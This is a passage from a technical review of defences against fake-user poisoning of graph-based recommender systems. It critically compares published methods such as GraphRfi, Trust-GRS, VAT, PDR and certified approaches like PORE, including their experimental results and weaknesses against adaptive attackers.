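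The classifier reached an F1 of 0.990 on Yelp and 0.976 on Amazon's Movies & TV dataset. On Yelp, its precision and detection rate imply a false-alarm rate of about 0.5%. If only 1% of accounts were fake and the detection and false-alarm rates stayed the same, precision would fall from 99% to about 68%. The Amazon score is less informative than it looks because the ratio of helpful votes both determines the labels and is one of the classifier's inputs. Zhang and colleagues called a user genuine if more than 70% of the votes on the user's reviews were "helpful" and fraudulent if fewer than 30% were. Under this rule, someone who sincerely writes reviews that most readers dislike counts as a fraudster.

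GraphRfi needs reliable labels, and *Towards Adversarially Robust Recommendation from Adaptive Fraudster Detection* later showed that it fails against a tailored attack when some fake users are labelled as genuine.

### Trust-GRS: scores without labels

Mu, Liu and colleagues presented *Trust-GRS* at the AAAI conference in 2025. It estimates trust without labels and uses it in aggregation. They trained LightGCN on data containing fake users from nine attacks and found that, early in training, the loss fell faster on fake users than on real ones. They suspect this is because the fakes are few and structurally similar.

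This does not necessarily contradict GraphRfi's assumption that fakes are hard to predict, because the two methods measure different things. GraphRfi measures errors in predicting the star ratings of reviewers who may have acted separately, while Trust-GRS measures how quickly a model learns which items each user has interacted with when a batch of users share the same targets. Each signal could correctly identify its own kind of fake but be misleading for the other kind.

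Mu and colleagues first tried deleting the users with the lowest loss after five passes over the training data. When they deleted 1% of the data, 98% of what they removed was fake, but this fell to 65% when they deleted 10%. The target items still appeared in recommendations, and at the highest deletion rates recommendation quality fell by up to 41%.

Trust-GRS therefore uses the lowest-loss users only as a starting point. Its first stage, Shilling-Rank, works as follows:

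1. Train for five epochs and take the 0.5% of users with the lowest loss. Mu and colleagues expect almost all of these to be fake.
2. Build a small graph of these users and their items, and score each item with a variant of PageRank, the algorithm that ranks web pages by their links. Items that more of these users share score higher.
3. Rescale the scores so that the lowest becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1, and read the result as the probability that the item is an attack target. Items outside the small graph get 0.
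4. Give every user in the full dataset the average probability of the items in that user's record. This can reach fakes whom the first step missed.

Because the third step rescales the scores, unless they are all equal, some item always gets a probability of 1, even if nobody has attacked the platform. On clean data, the users with the lowest loss are genuine, and the highest-scoring item is something they have in common.

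In the second stage, trust is one minus the probability of being fake, and each message is multiplied by the sender's trust:

$$\mathbf{e}_i^{(k+1)} = \sum_{u \in N_i} \frac{t_u}{\sqrt{|N_i|}\sqrt{|N_u|}}\;\mathbf{e}_u^{(k)}$$

This follows Mu and colleagues' written description. Their printed formula uses the item's own trust instead of $t_u$, which would shrink all the item's incoming messages equally and leave the fakes' share at 80%.

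Even the version that uses the sender's trust barely reduces the influence of fake users. Suppose a fake profile contains five targets and 45 fillers, and Shilling-Rank scores the targets 1 and everything else 0. The fake's probability is 5/50, so its trust is 0.9. A genuine user with 50 interactions, one of them with a target, has a trust of 0.98. In the running example, the fakes' share falls only from 80% to 79%. The item weights matter much more, because a target with a trust of 0 sends no messages, so the fakes can't influence genuine users through it.

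Mu and colleagues also found that graded probabilities weren't always enough against the strongest attacks, so they added a threshold. Items above the threshold get a probability of 1, and suspected items at or below it get 0, which removes them from aggregation. On MovieLens 1M, the CLeaR attack gave its target items a hit rate of 0.29% in lists of fifty with no defence, 0.22% with graded probabilities, 0.09% with a threshold of 0.8, and zero with a threshold of 0.6.

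### Contrastive learning and the modified distance

Trust-GRS also changes the contrastive objective that many newer recommenders add. In the part that pushes the embeddings of different users and items apart, Mu and colleagues multiply the similarity of each pair of nodes *a* and *b* by

$$f_{ab} = t_a t_b + \beta\,|t_a - t_b|$$

with β = 10. Two fully trusted nodes get a factor of 1, as in the ordinary loss. A trusted node and a wholly distrusted one get 10, so the loss pushes them apart much harder, while two distrusted nodes get 0. The factor is sensitive to small errors. A genuine user with a trust of 0.9 gets 1.9 when paired with a fully trusted one, so nearly doubling the push depends on a difference of only 0.1.

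Mu and colleagues tested Trust-GRS against 12 attacks on MovieLens 1M, DouBan and Epinions. Each attack had an injection rate of 5% and promoted five unpopular items that had appeared in no user's recommendation list before the attack. With LightGCN as the recommender, Trust-GRS reduced the targets' hit rate to zero in all 36 combinations of attack and dataset. They then tested the two strongest attacks on four recommenders with contrastive objectives and again reported hit rates of zero in every case. The table gives hit rates in lists of fifty for CLeaR on MovieLens 1M.

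| Recommender | No defence | Anti-FakeU | Trust-GRS |
|---|---|---|---|
| LightGCN | 0.29% | 0.13% | 0% |
| SGL (contrastive) | 3.7% | 1.2% | 0% |
| SimGCL (contrastive) | 9.5% | 0.007% | 0% |
| XSimGCL (contrastive) | 9.0% | 9.1% | 0% |

These attacks barely worked against plain LightGCN, but the same attack reached about thirty times as many recommendation lists when the recommender used XSimGCL's contrastive objective. In a test on XSimGCL, the modified contrastive loss alone reduced CLeaR's hit rate from 9.0% to 0.09%, and the weighted aggregation alone reduced it to 1.7%.

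There is reason for some caution about a defence that gets exactly zero everywhere. The main experiments used a threshold of 0.6, which was also the highest value tested on MovieLens 1M that completely removed the strongest attacks. An operator who doesn't know which attack to expect would not have such results to guide the choice. Lowering the threshold also reduces accuracy because it catches more genuine items, and recommendation quality under CLeaR fell by up to 31% at the lowest setting. Mu and colleagues report a minimal effect on clean datasets. They also found that the early drop in loss is sharper when there are more fakes, so an injection rate of 5% favours the method more than the 1% that other researchers often use.

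Zero exposure was the correct result for these targets because nobody saw them before the attack. If fake users promote an item that already has a real audience, excluding it from aggregation may also hide it from people who would have liked it.

### Judging each edge by similarity

GraphRfi and Trust-GRS score users or items. Other methods score each interaction, which makes sense when an honest user's record contains a few bad entries, such as accidental clicks or gifts. *DeBaTeR* (2024) divides these methods into those that remove suspect interactions and those that give them less weight, and puts RocSE in the second group.

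*Towards Robust Neural Graph Collaborative Filtering via Structure Denoising and Embedding Perturbation* (Ye, Li and colleagues, 2023) presents RocSE, which weakens messages along interactions that look unreliable and adds noise to the embeddings. A contrastive objective keeps the noisy versions of each user or item similar. SimGCL adds random noise for the same purpose, but RocSE takes its noise from the embeddings of other users and items, so that the noise resembles what an attacker could cause.

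Ye and colleagues tested RocSE by adding random interactions to the records of existing users, equal to 10% or 20% of the training data. With 20% added, LightGCN lost more than 20% of its NDCG@10 on three of four datasets, while RocSE lost less than 3% on all four. RocSE also had the best scores on the original data, beating SimGCL by up to 8% on Amazon Books, so the denoising did not visibly reduce accuracy. It took 42% longer to train on the noisy Yelp data and 21% longer on the noisy Amazon data. *NPGCL* (2025), a later method that also perturbs embeddings, reports gains on both ordinary and noisy data.

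However, random noise is a poor substitute for a shilling attack. Random edges are scattered over the whole graph and their effects tend to cancel, whereas fake users in the same attack all connect to the same target. SimGCL coped with random noise better than LightGCN did in Ye and colleagues' tests, but it was far easier to attack in Mu and colleagues' tests. Good results with random noise are therefore weak evidence that a model can withstand fake users, and all of RocSE's results come from tests with random noise.

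*On the Vulnerability of Graph Learning-based Collaborative Filtering* (2023) sets out a simple edge-weighting rule in full. It multiplies the message between nodes *k* and *j* by

$$\eta_{kj} = \frac{c}{\max\left(c,\ \lVert \mathbf{e}_j - \mathbf{e}_k \rVert_2\right)}$$

for a chosen distance *c*. Neighbours within that distance keep their full weight, and those farther away lose weight in proportion. Because each neighbour acts by pulling the node towards itself, the rule caps any single pull at *c* divided by the node's degree. In tests it reduced the ranking changes caused by an attack to between 14% and 22% of what they were without it.

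The attack in those tests changed the graph after training. A planted edge then stands out because it joins a user and an item that the model never learned to bring together. When the fakes are present during training, the ranking loss pulls each fake user towards the target item. In the running example, four of the item's five neighbours are fake, so the item may end up closer to them than to its one genuine user. A similarity rule could then give each fake a weight of 1 and the genuine user 0.1, raising the fakes' share of the total weight from 80% to 98%.

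### Vulnerability-aware adversarial training

In *Improving the Shortest Plank*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2024) propose vulnerability-aware adversarial training (VAT), which alters the embeddings that the model learns rather than trying to find fake users or reduce their weight. Because it acts on embeddings, VAT isn't specific to graphs and works with matrix factorisation as well as LightGCN.

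Adversarial training in this form adds a second copy of the loss, which the model computes after a small, harmful change to its own embeddings:

$$L_{\text{adv}}(\Theta) = L(\Theta) + \lambda\,L(\Theta + \Delta)$$

Θ stands for all the embeddings, and Δ is the perturbation of limited length that raises the loss most. The model approximates Δ by following the gradient. Minimising the sum favours embeddings whose rankings stay stable under such perturbations. An earlier method, APR, uses the same length limit for every user. Zhang and colleagues argue that this is wasteful, because an attack usually reaches only a minority of users and a large perturbation may harm the rest.

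To find a sign of which users are vulnerable, they attacked recommenders trained on Gowalla for 300 epochs and checked every 30 epochs which users had a target item in their top fifty recommendations. Most users were never affected, and almost none were affected at every check. With LightGCN, users with a low training loss were affected more often than users with a high loss. They argue that a model that fits a user's record closely also learns the false connections between that record and the target. VAT therefore aims to apply larger perturbations to users with a lower loss.

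The published formula doesn't do this. It sets each user's perturbation in proportion to

$$g_u = \sigma\left(\left(\frac{L_u - \bar L}{\bar L}\right)^{-1}\right)$$

where $L_u$ is the user's loss, $\bar L$ is the average, and σ is the logistic function. A user with zero loss gets 0.27 and one with twice the average loss gets 0.73, which is the reverse of the stated aim. Multiplying the fraction by −1 instead of inverting it would swap the two values and match the description, so this may be a misprint.

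Zhang and colleagues tested four attacks with 1% fake users promoting five unpopular items. The table gives the average hit rate of these items in lists of fifty recommendations for LightGCN on Yelp2018, which has 31,668 users. StDenoise removes interactions between dissimilar users and items.

| Defence | Random | Bandwagon | DP | Rev |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.38% | 1.29% | 0.45% | 1.76% |
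| StDenoise | 0.06% | 1.61% | 3.94% | 5.97% |
| GraphRfi | 0.43% | 0.96% | 0.58% | 1.60% |
| APR | 0.29% | 1.05% | 0.37% | 1.14% |
| VAT | 0.08% | 0.69% | 0.37% | 0.93% |

The DP and Rev attacks compute their profiles by optimisation. VAT reduced all four hit rates, by between 19% and 78%, but under Rev a target still reached almost 300 people on average, compared with about 560 without a defence. The 21.5% reduction that Zhang and colleagues highlight is relative to the best other defence in each test.

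StDenoise's results fit the argument about similarity. It was the best defence against random profiles, but it more than tripled the success of Rev and made DP almost nine times as successful. GraphRfi was trained on examples of the random attack only, so the other three columns show its results on attacks absent from its training. It helped against two of them but made DP more successful. On Gowalla it cut the random attack's hit rate by more than half, but on Yelp2018 it didn't help even against that attack.

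*Adversarial Graph Perturbations for Recommendations at Scale* (2022) uses the same worst-case training but perturbs the graph's structure instead of the embeddings. This is closer to what an attacker does, since fake users add edges and can't edit embeddings directly.

### Accuracy on clean data and unusual users

Most platforms will run a defence mainly when nobody is attacking, so its effect on clean data matters a great deal. Zhang and colleagues measured this effect for matrix factorisation. The hit rates below show how often users' own hidden interactions appeared in lists of twenty recommendations.

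| Defence | Gowalla | Yelp2018 | MIND |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11.35% | 3.76% | 1.20% |
| GraphRfi | 10.43% | 3.73% | 1.20% |
| APR | 13.06% | 4.09% | 1.22% |
| VAT | 13.42% | 4.11% | 1.26% |

GraphRfi lowered the hit rate by 8% in relative terms on Gowalla and by 1% or less on the other two datasets. VAT improved accuracy on all three, but APR had already achieved about four-fifths of the gain on Gowalla and most of it on Yelp2018, so the improvement comes largely from adversarial training in general. Zhang and colleagues suggest that perturbations correct overfitting. *Understanding and Improving Adversarial Collaborative Filtering for Robust Recommendation* (2024) offers a theoretical argument that one more epoch of adversarial training leaves a lower error than one of ordinary training if the perturbation is small enough compared with the user's embedding.

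The size of the gain on Gowalla is less certain. Without a defence, NDCG@20 was 7.2% on clean data and 8.2% under the DP attack, while the hit rate fell. An attack with 1% fake users is unlikely to improve rankings by that much, so the clean baseline may have been poorly tuned.

These are averages over users, which can hide serious losses for a few people. If 5% of users lose 40% of their recommendation quality and everyone else gains 2%, the average falls by only 0.1%. The people at risk differ between methods. GraphRfi can give less weight to someone whose ratings are hard to predict. A similarity rule weakens an interaction that doesn't fit the rest of a person's history, which may be a mistake or the start of a new interest. Trust-GRS may share the group detectors' weakness with small communities of enthusiasts, because a model could learn their similar records quickly.

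Weakening the interactions of honest users with unusual tastes can also undermine the defence itself. In the running example, the one honest person who likes the obscure item is the only neighbour whose message opposes the fakes, and a defence that gives less weight to unusual tastes will weaken that message too. Reporting accuracy separately for people who mostly choose unpopular items, on data with no planted users, would show how often the defence weakens honest interactions.

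## Experiments in which the attacker adapts to the defence

When researchers run several attacks against a defence and report the highest hit rate that any of them reached, they have found a lower limit on the possible harm. Write $H(a)$ for the target's hit rate under attack $a$, $T$ for the attacks in the test, and $A$ for every attack within the attacker's budget. Then

$$\max_{a \in T} H(a) \;\le\; \max_{a \in A} H(a)$$

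and the gap between the two sides can be large. It is likely to be largest when every attack in $T$ is older than the defence. Many defences start from some property that separates planted edges from genuine ones in known attacks, such as low similarity between the two ends, and then delete or weaken the edges that have it. The older attacks had no reason to avoid that property. An attacker who knows the rule would spend the same budget on edges that the rule leaves alone.

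An adaptive attack is designed with knowledge of the defence it faces. The harm it causes is still only a lower limit on the harm an attacker could cause, but it is usually much closer to the maximum than the harm from a non-adaptive attack.

### GraphRfi and its labels

GraphRfi reduces a user's weight in the training loss when its classifier labels the user as fake. In *Towards Adversarially Robust Recommendation from Adaptive Fraudster Detection*, Lai, Zhu and colleagues tested it against an attacker who knows the data and the recommendation algorithm. Their attack, MetaC, searches for the fake ratings that most increase the target items' exposure after the recommender has trained on those ratings.

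The experiments used Yelp reviews of 201 restaurants and hotels by 38,063 users, and Amazon reviews of 71,187 film and television items by 39,578 users. The planted accounts numbered 0.3% to 2% of users. Each gave at most 15 ratings, and the accounts promoted five randomly chosen items. In the main tests, 30% of the planted accounts were correctly labelled as fraudulent, to represent fakes the platform had already caught. The other 70% were labelled as genuine.

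MetaC promoted the target items under GraphRfi more than the older attacks did, on both datasets and at every injection rate. Lai and colleagues plotted these hit rates without giving the values, so readers have to use a related test to judge how much GraphRfi's protection weakened. In that test, they attached the same kind of classifier, trained on fixed labels, to a matrix factorisation recommender. On the Amazon data with 1% fake users, MetaC raised the targets' hit rate in lists of ten recommendations from 18.3% to 60.6% with no defence and to 56.3% with the classifier.

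To find the cause, Lai and colleagues followed GraphRfi's fraud scores through training. Correctly labelled fakes kept high scores, while the scores of fakes labelled "genuine" fell steadily and ended close to those of real customers. The training loss makes this hard to avoid. For a user labelled "genuine", the classification term is $-\ln(1-\hat y_u)$, which is smallest when the fraud score $\hat y_u$ is 0, and the user's ratings then count in full. This term protects mislabelled fakes as well as honest customers with unpredictable ratings. With 1% fakes on Yelp, about 266 of the 381 fake accounts would regain nearly all their influence.

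The attacker therefore only needs to evade whatever process supplied the labels, and doesn't need to fool GraphRfi's classifier. MetaC's published objective models the recommender's rating errors but not the classifier, so the attack is not fully adaptive. An attack that modelled both might do more damage.

Lai (2025) writes in *Trustworthy Graph Learning* that attacks on GraphRfi can succeed whatever share of the fake users are labelled correctly, so wrong labels may not be the only problem. The attacks may succeed because GraphRfi's weights limit a fake user's influence on the loss but not on the messages passed between nodes.

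### How PDR revises its labels

Lai and colleagues' replacement, the Posterior-Detection Recommender (PDR), treats a label as evidence that could be wrong. An account with a fraud label starts with a 0.99 probability of being fake, and an account with the label "genuine" starts with 0.20. These are the priors. A neural network then estimates a posterior probability from the user's embedding, and the posterior probability of being genuine becomes the weight on that user's ratings. Write $p_u(c)$ and $q_u(c)$ for the prior and posterior probability that user *u* belongs to class *c*, which is either fake or genuine. PDR replaces GraphRfi's cross-entropy with

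$$L_{\text{IP}} = \sum_u \sum_c q_u(c)\,\ln\frac{\sum_v q_v(c)}{p_u(c)}$$

Differentiating this loss shows that it raises a user's fake probability if the user's prior odds of being fake are higher than the platform-wide odds (the total fake probability divided by the total genuine probability), and lowers it if they are lower. A user labelled "genuine" has prior odds of 0.2/0.8, or 1/4. About 20% of the original users in the Yelp data have a fraud label, so the platform-wide odds are also close to 1/4, and the loss barely changes such a user's fake probability. The network can then base that probability on how closely the account resembles known fakes. Under GraphRfi's cross-entropy loss, the same label would push the fake probability towards zero throughout training.

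If no account had a fraud label, this loss on its own would raise the estimated probability that an account is fake until it averaged 20%, even on a platform with no fakes. An even increase would leave everyone's relative influence unchanged, but the loss would do harm if the network assigned the higher probabilities mainly to people with unusual histories.

PDR also corrects the priors themselves. Lai and colleagues had noticed that the posteriors eventually drift back to the priors, probably through overfitting, so they let confident posteriors change the priors before that happens. The corrections begin once the classifier separates the two classes reasonably well on the training data. If $q$ is a user's posterior probability of being fake and $p$ the prior, the initial rule is

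$$p \leftarrow \begin{cases} 0.95\,p + 0.05\,q & \text{if } q > 0.85 \\ 0.95\,p - 0.05\,(1-q) & \text{if } q < 0.4 \\ p & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

with the result kept between 0 and 1. The middle band, where nothing changes, widens as training continues.

Suppose a fake has the label "genuine", so that its prior $p$ starts at 0.20. A posterior of 0.9 raises $p$ to 0.235. A posterior of 0.1 lowers it to 0.145, and three more posteriors of 0.1 bring it to zero. The prior therefore falls faster than it rises. This makes sense when most users are honest, but a fake that looks ordinary early in training can quickly recover its full weight.

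### How much PDR recovered

The table shows the target items' hit rate in top-ten lists for the matrix factorisation recommender, with 1% fake users. PoisonT is an older optimised attack, and "fixed labels" refers to the classifier trained as in GraphRfi.

| Data | Attack | No defence | Fixed labels | PDR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp (21.4% before attack) | PoisonT | 30.2% | 26.5% | 25.2% |
| Yelp | MetaC | 70.1% | 33.9% | 30.9% |
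| Amazon (18.3% before attack) | PoisonT | 35.2% | 28.2% | 20.0% |
| Amazon | MetaC | 60.6% | 56.3% | 53.9% |

Lai and colleagues ran both attacks at five injection rates on each dataset, and PDR beat the fixed labels in all 20 tests, though often by a small margin. Against MetaC on Yelp, for example, PDR prevented 80% of the increase in hit rate and the fixed labels prevented 74%. On Amazon, PDR prevented 90% of the increase under PoisonT but only 16% under MetaC, so testing with PoisonT alone would have missed its weakness against MetaC.

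Sparse data probably explain part of the difference between the datasets. An average Amazon item has about three ratings, so the 277 or so mislabelled fakes would outnumber its real reviewers by more than eighty to one. An average Yelp business has about 335 ratings. The Amazon results also depend on only five targets, one of which seems to have been popular already. Before any attack, the hit rate in lists of fifty was 20.0%, as it would be if one target appeared in every user's list and the other four in none.

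Deleting the 30% of fake accounts the platform had identified was sometimes no better than leaving GraphRfi unchanged. Lai and colleagues explain that deletion removes examples the classifier could learn from. An operator who bans a fake account should therefore keep its record for training the detector.

The PDR paper doesn't describe an attack redesigned to defeat PDR. Its results so far come from attacks designed without PDR in mind, the same kind of evidence that had made GraphRfi look safer than it was.

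### General GNN defences

GraphRfi is one system, so its failure may not be typical. In *Are Defenses for Graph Neural Networks Robust?* (2023), Mujkanovic, Geisler and colleagues tested a wider range of defences on node classification, where a GNN predicts a category for each node. Their main tests used two citation graphs, in which the nodes are papers. They surveyed 49 published defences, chose seven to cover the main types, and designed attacks for each. They chose the seven before running any experiments and reported every result, so they did not pick out the failures.

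Several of the seven defences closely resemble recommender defences. Jaccard-GCN deletes edges between nodes with dissimilar features, much as StDenoise does for users and items. GNNGuard filters neighbours by similarity during aggregation. Soft-Median-GDC replaces the usual weighted average of neighbours with a softened median, so that a few extreme messages have less effect. The other four are SVD-GCN, ProGNN, RGCN and GRAND.

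Mujkanovic and colleagues measured robustness as the area under the curve of accuracy against the number of changed edges. For attacks on the whole graph, they counted only the accuracy above that of a model that ignores the graph, because below that level an operator would do better to discard the edges. Adaptive attacks lowered these scores by 40% on average compared with attacks designed for an undefended GNN. Almost half of the defences did worse than an undefended graph convolutional network, and most of the rest made no meaningful difference. GRAND and the soft-median method kept some advantage in some settings, but less than their developers had reported. GRAND's advantage was clearer on one of the two citation graphs.

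Mujkanovic and colleagues first retuned the defences to be as robust as possible without losing accuracy on clean data, because many did poorly with their published settings. Devising a first working attack took only about half an hour for Jaccard-GCN and three days for SVD-GCN. On one of the graphs, SVD-GCN's accuracy fell below 24% after changes equal to 2% of the edges.

They also published their altered graphs as a minimum test for new defences. A defence that fails on any of these graphs is not robust, but passing on all of them is only weak evidence that it is. For example, SVD-GCN would have passed part of the test if the collection had not included the graphs made specifically to attack it.

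The 40% figure shouldn't be applied to recommenders. These attackers could add or delete any edge within their budget, and deletions were especially useful against GNNGuard, GRAND and the soft-median method, but someone who controls only fake accounts can't delete a genuine customer's purchases. Mujkanovic and colleagues acknowledge that a real attacker is unlikely to know everything about the model and data, so tests with less informed attackers remain relevant. They also left out adversarial training, the family of defences that includes VAT.

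The problem with fixed filters does carry over. If a defence removes edges below some similarity threshold, the attacker can look for harmful edges above it. The soft median has a different limit. In the earlier example of an obscure item, four of the five neighbours are fake, so the median message comes from a fake neighbour.

### Contrastive recommenders

*Unveiling Vulnerabilities of Contrastive Recommender Systems to Poisoning Attacks* (2023, presented at KDD 2024) found that contrastive learning, which researchers had hoped would reduce the influence of planted edges, makes recommenders more susceptible to attacks that promote particular items. The study concerns recommendation itself and used four real datasets. It attributes this susceptibility mainly to the contrastive loss spreading the embeddings over the whole space.

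The spread can be measured from the embeddings' spectrum, which is the set of singular values of the matrix whose rows are the embeddings. Each singular value measures how far the embeddings extend along one of a set of perpendicular directions. With two directions and singular values of 9 and 1, the first direction accounts for 81/82, or about 99%, of the total squared length. If the two values are equal, each direction accounts for half. A flatter spectrum therefore means more widely dispersed embeddings. The study's own attack, CLeaR, flattens the spectrum further while making the target items more visible.

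Dispersion probably helps an obscure target by weakening the advantage of popular items. If most of the variation lies along one direction that largely reflects popularity, the same best-sellers score well for nearly everyone and fill the recommendation lists. A more even spread leaves room for other items, including planted ones. If so, the weakness is hard to separate from a benefit operators want, because the same spread can help genuine niche products reach interested people.

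In later tests by Mu and colleagues, the CLeaR attack did far better against contrastive recommenders than against plain LightGCN, which agrees with the main finding. Trust-GRS reduced CLeaR's hit rates to zero, but CLeaR is older than Trust-GRS, so this was not an adaptive test. *When Graph Contrastive Learning Backfires* (2025) returns to the spectral weakness and also covers a defence.

### Adding features from language models

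Language models may also make a GNN more robust. If a node has text attached, a language model can turn the text into an embedding that the GNN uses as the node's input features. An attacker who corrupts only the edges leaves these features intact.

Ma, Wang and Yan (2026), in *Are LLM-Enhanced Graph Neural Networks Robust against Poisoning Attacks?*, tested poisoning attacks on node classification. They combined eight ways of producing features from language models with three types of GNN, giving 24 models, and compared these with GNNs that used simpler text features such as word counts. Three of the four datasets were citation graphs, and the fourth linked Amazon products that people buy together. One citation graph contained only papers from 2023 onwards, which reduced the chance that the answers were in the language models' training data.

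The table shows the accuracy of a graph convolutional network on selected nodes before and after Nettack, an established attack that changed up to five edges per node here. The language-model column gives the highest accuracy among the eight methods after the attack. The pre-attack figures are derived from the relative drops that Ma and colleagues report.

| Dataset | Simple features | Language-model features |
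|---|---|---|
| Cora (papers) | 85% → 58% | 85% → 68% |
| Pubmed (papers) | 89% → 71% | 90% → 85% |
| Amazon products | 85% → 75% | 89% → 86% |
| Papers from 2023 onwards | 68% → 56% | 78% → 67% |

On Cora and Pubmed, the two kinds of model were almost equally accurate before the attack, so the gap afterwards reflects a gain in robustness. On the recent papers, the language-model version was 11 points more accurate after the attack, but it had been about nine points more accurate before it. The benefit also varied with the type of GNN. With a graph attention network on the recent papers, six of the eight language-model methods lost a larger share of their accuracy than the simple features did. Most of Ma and colleagues' comparisons favour language-model features, but their conclusion that these features consistently improve robustness to such attacks is too strong.

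The attacker in these tests knew the graph and the text but not the model being attacked, so the tests were not adaptive. Ma and colleagues also found that corrupting the text and edges together did more damage than corrupting either alone. They propose cleaning the graph using language-model embeddings, which worked well in their tests and sometimes made accuracy higher than on the original graph. After what happened to Jaccard-GCN, this sort of defence needs testing against an attacker who knows how the cleaning works.

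Other work on node classification is less favourable. *Can Large Language Models Improve the Adversarial Robustness of Graph Neural Networks?* (2024) found that language models helped, but attacks on the edges still reduced accuracy by 23.1% on average. In *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses on Graph-aware Large Language Models (LLMs)*, Olatunji, Boenisch and colleagues (2025) applied existing attacks designed for graph-based models to systems in which a language model takes in the graph and makes the prediction itself.

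Ma and colleagues argue that results from node classification extend to other graph tasks because all of them rely on passing messages between neighbours. That is doubtful for recommenders. LightGCN uses no text and learns its starting embeddings from the interaction records, including the planted ones, so it has no separate source of information. Product descriptions would give a recommender a source that fake ratings could not alter. But the seller who buys the fake ratings usually also writes the promoted product's description, so the text is least trustworthy for promoted products.

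## Mathematical guarantees against fake users

Attack experiments give a lower limit on the harm that fake users can do, whereas a certificate proves an upper limit for a stated budget, such as ten fake accounts. This limit holds even against adaptive attackers who know the defence in full. It may be far above the harm that any real attack would do, so a high limit doesn't show that the recommender is vulnerable.

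Jia, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *PORE*, presented at the USENIX Security conference, certify each genuine user's recommendation list separately. They call a recommender (*e*, *r*)-provably robust for user *u* if

$$\min_{M' \in \mathcal{L}(M,e)} |I_u \cap \mathcal{T}(M',u)| \ge r$$

Here $M$ is the matrix of genuine ratings, $\mathcal{L}(M,e)$ is the set of matrices that an attacker could produce by adding at most *e* rows to $M$, and $\mathcal{T}(M',u)$ is the list of *N* items recommended to user *u* based on the matrix $M'$. $I_u$ can be any set of items. *r* measures the list's stability if $I_u$ is the list that *u* would get without an attack, and its quality under attack if $I_u$ contains items that *u* is known to like.

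The guarantee holds even if the attacker knows all the data and the algorithm, and even if each fake user rates every item. It assumes that genuine users' rows in $M$ stay fixed, so it doesn't cover hijacked accounts. Fake users already in $M$ count as genuine, so the certificate covers only additional fakes.

### How PORE works

PORE trains many recommenders on small random samples of users, in the hope that most samples contain no fakes:

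1. Draw *s* users at random and train an ordinary recommender on their ratings alone.
2. Let this recommender pick one item for each user in the sample. Users outside the sample get nothing from it.
3. Repeat with new samples, counting each pick as a vote.
4. Recommend to each user the *N* items with the most votes.

Jia and colleagues illustrate this with four genuine users, one fake user and samples of two users each. The third user is in three of the four samples shown. Two of those samples contain no fake user, and the recommenders built from them both pick item 1. The recommender built from the other sample, which contains the fake user, picks item 2, so item 1 wins by two votes to one.

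With *n* genuine users and *e* fakes, the share of samples that contain no fake is

$$\frac{\binom{n}{s}}{\binom{n+e}{s}}$$

With 1,000 genuine users and 10 fakes, a random sample of 100 users has about a 35% chance of containing no fakes. Samples of 20 would raise that chance to 82%, but each recommender would then have only 20 users to learn from.

It may seem that 35% is too low for a vote to protect anyone, since fakes could control the other 65%. The theorem shows why some protection remains. Let $p_i$ be the share of all possible samples whose recommender picks item *i* for user *u*. Apart from rounding, PORE guarantees *r* items from $I_u$ if

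$$\underline{p}_r > \min_{1 \le c \le N-r+1} \frac{\overline{p}(H_c) + \sigma}{c}, \qquad \sigma = \frac{s}{n+e}\cdot\frac{\binom{n+e}{s}}{\binom{n}{s}} - \frac{s}{n}$$

The left side is a lower bound on the vote share of the *r*th strongest item in $I_u$. On the right, $H_c$ contains the *c* weakest of the $N-r+1$ strongest rivals outside $I_u$, and $\overline{p}(H_c)$ is an upper bound on their combined share. σ represents the votes from samples that contain both *u* and a fake user, on the same scale as the clean votes. In the worst case, the attacker controls all of these votes.

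To leave fewer than *r* items from $I_u$ in the list, the attacker must lift $N-r+1$ rivals above the *r*th one. Each recommender casts only one vote per user, so the attacker has to divide the contaminated votes among those rivals. In the example, there are about 1.8 contaminated votes for every clean one, which is enough to lift a single rival above any genuine item. If the attacker has to lift ten rivals, each gets only 0.18 contaminated votes per clean vote. An item with 30% of the clean votes would then stay in the list if the ten rivals together had no more than half of the clean votes. The theorem can guarantee at most three items out of ten in this example, regardless of how the clean votes are distributed. With samples of 20 users, it can guarantee at most nine.

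An attacker must lift several rival items to defeat PORE's guarantee, but a shilling attack usually promotes only one. A guarantee covering nine of ten recommendations would still let that item take the remaining place in every user's list. Jia and colleagues claim protection only against attacks that aim to make recommendations worse overall. They leave for future work a limit on how many people see a promoted item.

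### Removing users and ratings at random

PORE lets a fake user rate the entire catalogue, which would make the fake easy to spot. *Node-aware Bi-smoothing* (Lai, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) instead assumes that each fake adds at most *b* edges. The method makes many random copies of the user-item graph, removing each user's entire record with probability $p_n$ and deleting individual edges with probability $p_e$. It trains a recommender on each copy and lets the recommenders vote, as in PORE. A user with no remaining edges in a copy gets no vote from that copy's recommender, because many graph-based recommenders can't make predictions for users who were absent from training.

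A planted profile does no harm in a copy if the random deletions remove all of its edges. For *e* fakes, the probability of this is

$$\hat{p} = \left(p_n + (1-p_n)\,p_e^{\,b}\right)^e$$

If each recommender again picks one item per user, the method guarantees *r* items when

$$\hat{p}\,\underline{p}_r > \min_{1 \le c \le N-r+1} \frac{\overline{p}(H_c) + (1-\hat{p})(1-p_0)}{c}$$

where $p_0$ is the probability that a copy contains none of *u*'s own ratings.

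Removing users raises $\hat{p}$ far more than deleting edges does. With ten fakes, ten edges each and $p_n = 0.9$, removing users alone gives $\hat{p} = 0.35$, almost the same as PORE's samples of 10% of users. Also deleting half of the remaining edges hardly changes this, since the chance of deleting all ten edges of a surviving fake is about one in a thousand. Deleting 90% of them raises $\hat{p}$ to 0.51, but the recommenders then train on about 1% of the ratings. Deleting edges without removing users would be almost useless, because the chance of deleting all 100 planted edges is about 0.003% even when $p_e = 0.9$.

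### The certified values

Jia and colleagues plot their certified scores for three MovieLens datasets but don't list the values. Lai and colleagues give figures for both methods on the smallest, MovieLens 100K, which has 943 users. Precision is the share of a ten-item list that matches the user's hidden ratings, and recall is calculated from the same lists. The columns with fake users show the lowest average that any attack within the budget could cause, according to the proof.

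| Measure | Method | No fakes | 3 fakes | 5 fakes | 10 fakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Precision | PORE | 0.203 | 0.056 | 0.038 | 0.015 |
| Precision | Bi-smoothing | 0.209 | 0.081 | 0.053 | 0.018 |
| Recall | PORE | 0.170 | 0.050 | 0.037 | 0.018 |
| Recall | Bi-smoothing | 0.174 | 0.074 | 0.051 | 0.021 |

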